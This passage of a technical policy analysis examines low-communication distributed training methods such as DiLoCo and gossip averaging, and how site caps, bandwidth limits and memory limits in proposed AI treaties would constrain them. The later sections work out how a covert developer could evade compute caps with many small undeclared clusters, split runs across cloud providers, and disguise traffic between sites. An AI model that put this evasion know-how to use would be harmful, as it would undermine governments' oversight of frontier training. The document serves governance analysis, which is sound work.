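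Shah and Sun (2026), in *Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay*, tested such delays with DiLoCo's standard outer optimizer. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the final loss was 9.7 without a delay and 241 when updates arrived eight rounds late. Guessing evenly among all tokens would give a loss of 10.8. Eight rounds was the shortest delay they tried at this size, but a 25-million-parameter model diverged with a delay of four rounds.

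A simpler outer optimizer tolerated the same delay, which shows that the standard settings caused the failure. Without momentum, and with the outer learning rate cut from 0.7 to 0.1, the larger model's loss at eight rounds was 7.56. Shah and Sun's method, which uses Adam as the outer optimizer and shrinks updates according to their age, reached 7.20 after tuning.

These losses are close to what random guessing would give because the models were barely trained. The training set had only 30 million tokens, whereas a 1-billion-parameter model is normally trained on about 20 billion. Shah and Sun also used only two to four replicas with H = 8, and simulated the delays on a single accelerator. Their experiments show that long delays can destabilize training, but not how much loss they would add to a fully trained model. The delays they tested are far longer than the two steps, or one-twelfth of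 a round, that Decoupled DiLoCo normally allows.

Staleness can grow with the number of sites. If 64 equally fast sites train and the outer optimizer applies each update as soon as it arrives, it applies 63 other updates while one site completes a round. That site's update is then 63 versions old, which is risky unless each outer step is small. Collecting several updates before each outer step reduces the problem. *HeLoCo* (2026) instead corrects a late update block by block, keeping the blocks that agree with the outer momentum and weakening or redirecting those that don't.

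Other methods hide communication time by applying each update one round late. In Delayed DiLoCo, the replicas train through the next round while the all-reduce runs, then apply its result. Eager DiLoCo replaces each site's own share of the late average with that site's newest pseudo-gradient. The up-to-date share of the update falls from one half with two sites to one sixty-fourth with 64, so the correction becomes less useful as sites join.

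*LACCO* alternates between two sets of shared weights, so replicas can train from one while pseudo-gradients from the other cross the network. In experiments with up to 16 replicas and 500 million parameters, it reached lower losses than Delayed or Eager DiLoCo. The method hides transfer time but does not deal with slow or failed sites.

### Exchanging with one partner

Gossip averaging replaces the all-reduce with exchanges between a few sites at a time. In the pairwise version, sites pair up at random in each round and average only within their pair. Each site sends one copy of the model in a single step, however many sites take part, and a failed exchange affects only one pair.

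With M sites, one round of pairing leaves, on average, (M − 2) / (2(M − 1)) of the squared disagreement between them. This is 43% for 8 sites and 49% for 64, so the rate of mixing hardly changes. But information from one site needs at least three rounds to reach all 8 sites, and at least six to reach all 64.

Koneputugodage and colleagues at Pluralis Research, a decentralized-training company, combine gossip with DiLoCo by dividing communication into two parts. While the replicas train, the first part averages their weights from the end of the previous round. The second part is optional and averages the newest pseudo-gradients before the outer step, so the replicas must wait for it. Either part can average across pairs of sites or across all of them.

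Each replica starts the next round from its own latest weights, so its update is not stale. The price is greater disagreement between replicas. For plain SGD, the researchers' upper bound on this disagreement is

F = 1 + ρ₂ / (1 − ρ₁)

times the bound for DiLoCo, where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the fractions of squared disagreement that remain after each part. A background all-reduce with no second exchange has ρ₁ = 0 and ρ₂ = 1, so F is 2 for any number of sites.

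The company tested its own methods in the split-batch setup described earlier, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 10 billion tokens. The perplexities come from actual training, but the utilization figures come from a simulation with 200-megabit links.

| Method | Utilization, M = 8 | Perplexity, M = 8 | Loss above DiLoCo | Perplexity, M = 16 | Loss above DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 53% | 18.65 | | 19.99 | |
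| Background all-reduce | 100% | 19.42 | 1.4% | 21.39 | 2.3% |
| Background all-reduce and pairs | 66% | 18.80 | 0.3% | 20.70 | 1.2% |
| Pairs only | 66% | 19.37 | 1.3% | 22.24 | 3.6% |

All three alternatives reduce waiting but raise the loss, and the added loss grows with the number of replicas, most of all with pairs alone. The 0.3% difference is small enough to be noise, since each figure comes from one run.

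On slow links, accepting a higher loss in return for less waiting can still be worthwhile. Koneputugodage and colleagues estimate that training on 1 trillion tokens with 8 replicas would take 16 weeks with a background all-reduce and 29 weeks with DiLoCo, though the background all-reduce would produce a worse model. Judging roughly by how fast DiLoCo's loss fell between 10 and 30 billion tokens, closing the gap would take about 27% more training with 8 replicas and 50% more with 16. If steps take equally long, the background all-reduce nearly doubles useful computing time in both cases, so it would still reach the same loss sooner with 16 replicas, but by a smaller margin.

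None of these gossip tests used more than 16 replicas. They also assume consumer connections, over which DiLoCo spends much of its time waiting. For this model with eight replicas, Koneputugodage and colleagues recommend ordinary DiLoCo once links reach about 2 gigabits per second.

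## Many small facilities or a few large ones under a compute cap

Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips and a law limits how many may run at one site. A cap of 50,000 chips requires two sites, a cap of 12,500 requires eight, and a cap of about 1,560 requires 64. If each site trains one replica, the loss penalty shows how much computing power each cap wastes. The multipliers below are calculated from published losses, but the researchers did not publish the multipliers themselves.

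### From lost quality to lost compute

Horoi and colleagues trained a 178-million-parameter model and a 512-million-parameter model synchronously. The larger run used about 8.3 times the compute, and the loss fell from 2.881 to 2.633. If loss follows a power law in compute C between those points, so that L is proportional to C^(−k), then

k = ln(2.881 / 2.633) / ln 8.3 ≈ 0.043

A split run then does only as well as a synchronous run with 1/m of its compute, where

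m = (split loss / synchronous loss)^(1/k)

With eight replicas, the loss ratio is 2.675/2.633, or 1.016. Raising it to the power 1/k (about 23.5) gives a compute multiplier of 1.45.

The table applies this to the 512-million-parameter model. The last column compares the lower of Belilovsky and colleagues' SOAP and SPlus losses with the loss from synchronous SOAP, their best unsplit run.

| Sites | Chips per site | DiLoCo | IsoLoCo | IsoLoCo against one IsoLoCo replica | SOAP or SPlus |
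|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50,000 | 1.05 | 0.7 | 1.04 | |
| 8 | 12,500 | 1.45 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.15 |
| 64 | about 1,560 | 7.1 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

IsoLoCo's multipliers for two and eight sites are below 1 because even a single IsoLoCo replica beats synchronous AdamW, so the next column gives a better estimate of how much splitting degrades training.

A stricter cap increases the compute needed to reach a given loss, severely with standard DiLoCo and moderately with the best methods tested, SOAP and SPlus. With standard DiLoCo, a run that takes 100 days on one synchronous cluster would take about 145 days to reach the same loss at eight sites, 190 at 16, and about 710 at 64. With SOAP or SPlus, it would take 115 days at eight sites and about 200 at 64. Tightening the cap so that 64 sites replace eight therefore multiplies the compute needed by 4.9 with standard DiLoCo and by 1.8 with SOAP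 or SPlus.

### Making up the loss with more sites

A developer might buy more chips to make up for the computing power lost by splitting training across sites. Under a site cap, those chips have to go into additional sites, which raises the penalty again. The next table divides the number of fixed-size sites by the compute multiplier to give the number of sites that would do equally well if they trained synchronously.

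| Sites | Equivalent synchronous sites, DiLoCo | Equivalent synchronous sites, SOAP or SPlus |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 16 | 8.4 | 12 |
| 32 | 10 | 20 |
| 64 | 9 | 31 |
| 96 | | 41 |

With standard DiLoCo, adding sites stops helping at around 32. With SOAP or SPlus, 96 sites still do better than 64, though each added site contributes less than a third of its computing power.

The limit at 32 sites is less firm than it looks, because the multipliers come from runs that all used the same total compute. A developer with twice as many sites could train a larger model, which would probably lose less from splitting. The table does show why training for longer is often better than adding sites, because a longer run leaves M unchanged.

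### Why these multipliers are not forecasts

If 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips ran for 100 days at 40% of peak speed, they would perform about 3.4 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 11 million times the compute of the 512-million-parameter runs. In those runs, each of 64 replicas trained on only 16 sequences per step, far fewer than a large run would allow.

In Charles and colleagues' runs with eight replicas, the multiplier fell from about 1.6 at 180 million parameters to 1.25 at 2.4 billion. But as models grow, offsetting a given percentage rise in loss takes a larger percentage increase in compute. Offsetting a 1% rise takes about 26% more compute at the slope between Horoi and colleagues' two models, and about 34% more at the slope between Charles and colleagues' runs at 4 and 10 billion parameters.

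The calculation also assumes that split runs improve with compute at the same rate as synchronous ones. Between the two model sizes, the loss with 64 DiLoCo replicas fell faster than the synchronous loss. At that faster rate, the 64-replica run would need about 5 times the compute, instead of 7, to match the loss of the 512-million-parameter synchronous run.

Better methods may also lose some of their advantage as models grow. With eight replicas, IsoLoCo's loss was 2.4% below DiLoCo's at 512 million parameters but only 1.2% below it at 1 billion (2.421 compared with 2.450). Horoi and colleagues expect the gain to keep shrinking, partly because DiLoCo itself improves with size.

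For a frontier run at 64 sites, these figures support a conclusion about the direction of the effect but not its size. The evidence is firmer for eight sites, where most well-tuned results have a multiplier between about 1.1 and 1.5.

### Joining sites with fast links

M, the number of replicas, equals the number of facilities only if each facility trains its own replica. Facilities with fast enough links can combine their gradients at every step and act as one replica without losing quality, no matter how many there are.

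A design in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* takes this to an extreme. It joins 23 sites across the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity, into a 10-gigawatt cluster that trains synchronously. (The article's subtitle mentions a dozen sites.) The calculation runs as follows:

1. Ten gigawatts would power about 3.7 million GPUs. At 30% of peak speed, these perform 5 × 10²⁸ operations in about 100 days, enough to train a model of 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens if only 4 trillion parameters are active for each token.
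2. Extrapolating from smaller experiments gives a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens for that much data. The run then takes about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each.
3. To lengthen training by at most 5%, the sites must exchange their gradients in about a quarter of a second.
4. Signals need 24 milliseconds to cover the 4,800 kilometres of fibre. With links of 6 petabits per second between neighbouring sites, the whole exchange takes about 220 milliseconds.

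The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the datacenters' construction cost. The weakest assumption is the batch size, since the largest batch in DeepSeek-V3's training was 63 million tokens. If the best batch were a quarter of the assumed size, each step would last 1.2 seconds and the same exchange would add as much as 18% to the training time, which is still much less than the penalties for dozens of separate replicas.

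Companies have already tried multi-site training on a smaller scale. According to Epoch AI, Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across neighbouring datacenter buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two datacenters 1,000 kilometres apart.

A smaller model needs far less bandwidth between datacenters. In Charles and colleagues' simulation, synchronous training of a 405-billion-parameter model needs about 324 gigabits per second between datacenters to keep the chips computing 95% of the time. A single pair of fibres in Epoch AI's design carries about 51,000 gigabits per second.

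At Epoch AI's prices, servers and buildings for the pool of 100,000 chips would cost about $6.5 billion. If 64 sites formed a ring with 100 kilometres between neighbours, laying the fibre at $53,000 per kilometre would add about $340 million, or 5%. With eight sites, it would add about $42 million, or 0.7%. A developer allowed to lay that fibre would be unlikely to double its computing bill instead. Without a rule on links, therefore, for most of these site counts a site cap adds only a few percent to the developer's costs, whatever the DiLoCo curves predict.

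### What an interconnect rule can stop

A regulator could respond by limiting the bandwidth between sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers bandwidth limits between groups of chips (pods) that would make communication take up more than 99% of the time.

Low-communication training weakens a bandwidth limit. Suppose one exchange takes 99 times as long as one training step, so that chips that synchronize at every step compute for 1% of the time. Replicas that exchange every 100 steps would compute for about half the time, and replicas that exchange every 500 steps would compute for about 83% of it. The limit would still force the developer to train separate replicas and accept their loss penalty. But the regulator would have to reduce the permitted bandwidth another hundredfold to bring DiLoCo at H = 100 back to 1%.

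The alternative is to define a cluster by what the chips do. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treat chips as one cluster if any of these conditions holds:

- the chips are physically in the same place;
- the total bandwidth between their separate machines exceeds 25 gigabits per second;
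- a network connects them to perform workloads together.

The last condition covers DiLoCo at any link speed. A developer could not legally avoid the size limit by spreading replicas over many buildings, because the buildings would count as one cluster. But this condition is harder to enforce than a limit on link speed, because inspectors can measure a cable's capacity more easily than they can prove that two distant machines are training the same model.

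### The memory floor

A site can train its own replica only if the whole replica fits in the combined memory of its chips. With a common form of AdamW, each parameter needs about 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 4 for each of the optimizer's two running averages. A trillion-parameter model therefore needs 16 terabytes, or 200 chips with 80 gigabytes each. The intermediate results of the calculation take further memory.

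All three caps in the opening example are above this floor. A site with 1,560 such chips has about 125 terabytes of memory, enough for nearly 8 trillion parameters. A site capped below 200 chips could not hold a trillion-parameter replica, however good the averaged model would be.

Mixture-of-experts models reach the minimum site size sooner than their computing needs suggest, because each site must store all the weights, including those that most tokens skip. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, needs about 10.7 terabytes of memory, which takes 134 chips.

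Scher and colleagues include a memory limit for this reason. Their draft treaty requires monitoring for any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s or more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, that much memory holds 80 billion parameters. Training a model of that size on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 7.7 × 10²³ operations, slightly less than the 10²⁴ at which the draft bans training runs. For standard dense training, the memory limit and the ban therefore take effect at nearly the same scale. Storing optimizer state in fewer bytes, or in ordinary memory outside the accelerators, would let a larger model fit.

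### Splitting one model across sites

Sites too small to hold a whole replica of the model can share one. In pipeline parallelism, each site holds some of the model's layers, sends its output for every token to the next site, and sends gradients to the previous site during the backward pass. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes several such systems. In SWARM, a 2023 method, traffic grows in proportion to the model's width while computation grows with the square of the width, so communication takes relatively less time for larger models. Pluralis Research compressed the traffic by up to 100 times and trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way.

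A site with 16 H100s can hold at most 80 billion parameters of a dense model, so one replica of a trillion-parameter model spans 13 such sites. At 40% of peak speed, each site processes about 13,000 tokens per second. If the model passes 25,000 two-byte numbers per token from layer to layer, a site in the middle of the pipeline sends about 10.6 gigabits per second and receives as much. That is below the 25-gigabit limit in the draft treaty. Hundredfold compression would reduce it to about 106 megabits per second, a little under twice the 60 megabits that Epoch AI gives as a typical home upload speed.

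Sharing each replica among several sites also lowers M, the number of replicas. Sixty-four sites in groups of 16 would train only four replicas. An uncompressed pipeline gives the same result as ordinary training, so the only loss penalty would be the small one for M = 4.

A DiLoCo replica can work alone for minutes or hours, but a pipeline spread across sites needs every site and link working all the time. One failed site stops the whole replica, and the sites need many small batches in progress at once to stay busy while data travels. The sites in this example would also have too little computing power. Training the model on 20 tokens per parameter requires 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which would take all 64 sites more than nine years.

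### Where published proposals fall on the curve

The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s is about one-hundredth of the tightest cap in the opening example. Dividing 100,000 H100s into clusters of 16 would produce 6,250 clusters, far more than the 128 replicas in the largest DiLoCo experiment.

But the limit applies only to chips outside monitored facilities. Larger clusters may operate in declared facilities, where inspectors can check their use. Under Article V, governments are to avoid spreading chips over so many places that monitoring becomes infeasible. Governments must consolidate the chips further if the treaty's technical body asks. The draft thus pushes lawful computing towards a few large sites, and only developers who try to evade it face the penalty for using many small ones.

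The next table estimates how long an evader with undeclared clusters of 16 H100s, running at 40% of peak speed, would need to match a synchronous run of 10²⁴ operations. The estimates use the multipliers from the 512-million-parameter runs and exclude communication time. Scher and colleagues put the chips for one cluster at about $500,000 in 2025.

| Clusters | Cost of chips | No loss penalty | DiLoCo | SOAP or SPlus |
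|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.5 million | 5 years | | |
| 8 | $4 million | 230 days | 330 days | 260 days |
| 64 | $32 million | 29 days | 200 days | 59 days |

(Scher and colleagues assume faster operation and estimate that 16 H100s perform 10²² operations in about a week, compared with 18 days at the speed used here.) Even with the standard method, 64 clusters would finish in well under a year. The penalty makes evasion more expensive at this scale but does not prevent it.

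The size limit is a stronger barrier to bigger runs. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take 64 clusters almost eight years, even with no penalty. Finishing in six months would take about 1,000 clusters and $500 million of chips, and nobody has published a DiLoCo run with that many replicas.

*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters as a possible response to distributed training. If that proved insufficient, governments could also lower the permitted cluster size, but tracking would become more difficult and intrusive. A lower size limit would push an evader to a higher M, where the penalty is larger. A memory limit would restrict which models a site can hold, so the evader would have to train a smaller model or split one across sites.

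*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that sets limits on computation and can lower them as algorithms improve. A limit on a run's total operations is the same for any number of sites, but it restricts split runs somewhat more because they waste some of their compute. If a run split across 64 sites wastes half its compute, then at the limit it produces a model no better than a synchronous run that uses half as much compute.

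Better algorithms would make any fixed compute cap less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, progress would offset a sevenfold penalty in about 21 months and a twofold penalty in under eight. Their draft therefore also restricts research into training methods.

### Threat or manageable problem

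Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two arrangements that policy discussions often confuse. In distributed training, one organization coordinates several datacenters. In decentralized training, a community contributes computing power and no central body controls the run. They expect distributed training to help leading companies get around local power shortages. Decentralized training worries them more, because a government might have no obvious point at which to shut down a network without a central operator.

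Kryś and colleagues' concern about evasion applies to both many small facilities and a few large ones. Rules that apply above a threshold of training compute depend on somebody being able to see the whole run. A developer could rent chips from several cloud companies and keep each part of the run below the reporting threshold. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring, and they note that low-communication algorithms make it much more practical. Detecting it would require cloud companies to share information about their customers.

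*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that if distributed training keeps scaling, governments could within a decade become less able to detect frontier training runs. It also discusses the sceptical view of a researcher named Mueller, who holds that AI compute is simply distributed computing and that controlling it would mean controlling all distributed computing.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told Transformer for its article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that such fears are overstated. Only about a dozen companies own datacenters that could supply the compute for frontier models, even across several locations. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers already record their customers' use. Each site in a distributed frontier run would still be large, and laying fibre to connect the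 sites would require visible construction.

The part of this argument about ownership still holds under low-communication training, because splitting a run increases the number of chips it needs. The part about fibre is weaker, because in Charles and colleagues' simulation the 405-billion-parameter model at H = 100 needs only 7.5 gigabits per second for 80% utilization, which would not require a new cable between every pair of sites. A developer can use fast links and avoid the loss penalty, or use inconspicuous links and accept a penalty that grows with M. Heim and Pilz's reasoning is most convincing for runs with fast links, and the warnings from Kryś and colleagues better fit runs with inconspicuous ones.

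The article also mentions reinforcement learning as a way to avoid this choice. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by practising tasks and receiving scores, which takes fewer updates between chips than pre-training does. Many sites can generate attempts while a few update the weights. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, which Epoch AI calls the largest decentralized run of this type as of December 2025, gathered attempts from more than 800 machines. The DiLoCo curves don't apply to these machines, because they don't train their own replicas. If reinforcement learning accounts for most of a model's compute, a cap that forces many small sites would degrade training less than the pre-training experiments suggest.

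### Training over the internet

Epoch AI's analysis of training over the internet covers thousands of small contributors, the extreme form of many small sites. Epoch interprets Charles and colleagues' results as a 1.5-fold loss of compute with eight nodes, which is close to the multipliers for the smaller models in that study. Assuming that each further eightfold increase in nodes multiplies the loss by another 1.5, Epoch estimates a loss of about sixfold for 10,000 nodes, which it calls a naive estimate.

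The same rule predicts a multiplier of 2.25 for 64 nodes. At that scale, DiLoCo's multiplier in the 512-million-parameter model was already 7.1, while those of SOAP and SPlus were close to 2.25. Reaching 10,000 replicas with a sixfold loss would therefore require better methods than standard DiLoCo, unless the penalty is much smaller in large models.

Epoch AI considers frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible and sees the supply of chips as the main obstacle. At the end of 2025, the largest decentralized pre-training runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than the leading models. Their compute had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about five and a half years.

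Epoch AI concludes from two comparisons that decentralized networks could grow another 30 to 3,000 times but are unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade. The volunteer project Folding@home, at its peak, had enough raw computing power for a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. A network as valuable as Bitcoin's, at about $30 billion, might reach 3 × 10²⁷. Decentralized networks could still train models above a fixed regulatory threshold, so Epoch AI thinks they limit how small a model governments can regulate through large datacenters.

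### Building and hiding many sites

Small sites are not always more expensive to build. At the power per chip in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design, 100,000 chips need about 270 megawatts. Two sites would each draw 135 megawatts, eight would each draw 34, and 64 would each draw about 4. Requests to connect loads of 200 megawatts or more to the American grid take over 55 months to process, so a cap that forces developers to split the chips across two or eight sites could speed up construction. Utilities may also prefer several smaller customers to one large one that might go bankrupt.

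Each additional site also needs permits, skilled workers and security, and each link between sites is another possible point of failure. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer large campuses where they can get the power, and to split clusters across sites mainly above 10 gigawatts, with hundreds of megawatts to a few gigawatts at each location. A cap that required 64 small sites would add these burdens to the loss penalty.

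For a covert developer, more sites mean more chances of discovery. If inspectors have a 5% chance of finding each site in a year, independently of the others, their chance of finding at least one is 10% with two sites, 34% with eight and 96% with 64. Using 64 sites would be as safe as using eight only if each site were about eight times harder to find. That is possible, since a 4-megawatt facility is much less conspicuous than a 34-megawatt one. But the sites also have to communicate, and finding one could lead inspectors to the rest.

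*The Closing Window* suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious transfers, but warns that competent adversaries might disguise them. Even a small site can send a lot of traffic. If 16 H100s train a 10-billion-parameter replica on about 65,500 tokens per step, 100 steps take about 62 seconds. In a ring exchange at 16 bits per value, the site then sends about twice the model's 20 gigabytes, or 320 gigabits. That averages roughly 5.2 gigabits per second. Exchanging only every 500 steps would cut the average to a fifth, and also sending just 4 bits per value would cut it to about 0.26 gigabits per second.

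Irregular timing would make the pattern even harder to recognize. Kryś and colleagues point out that INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained over the internet, synchronized only every 38 minutes and that its operators could have delayed exchanges further. But longer intervals increase the training loss, probably by more when there are many sites.
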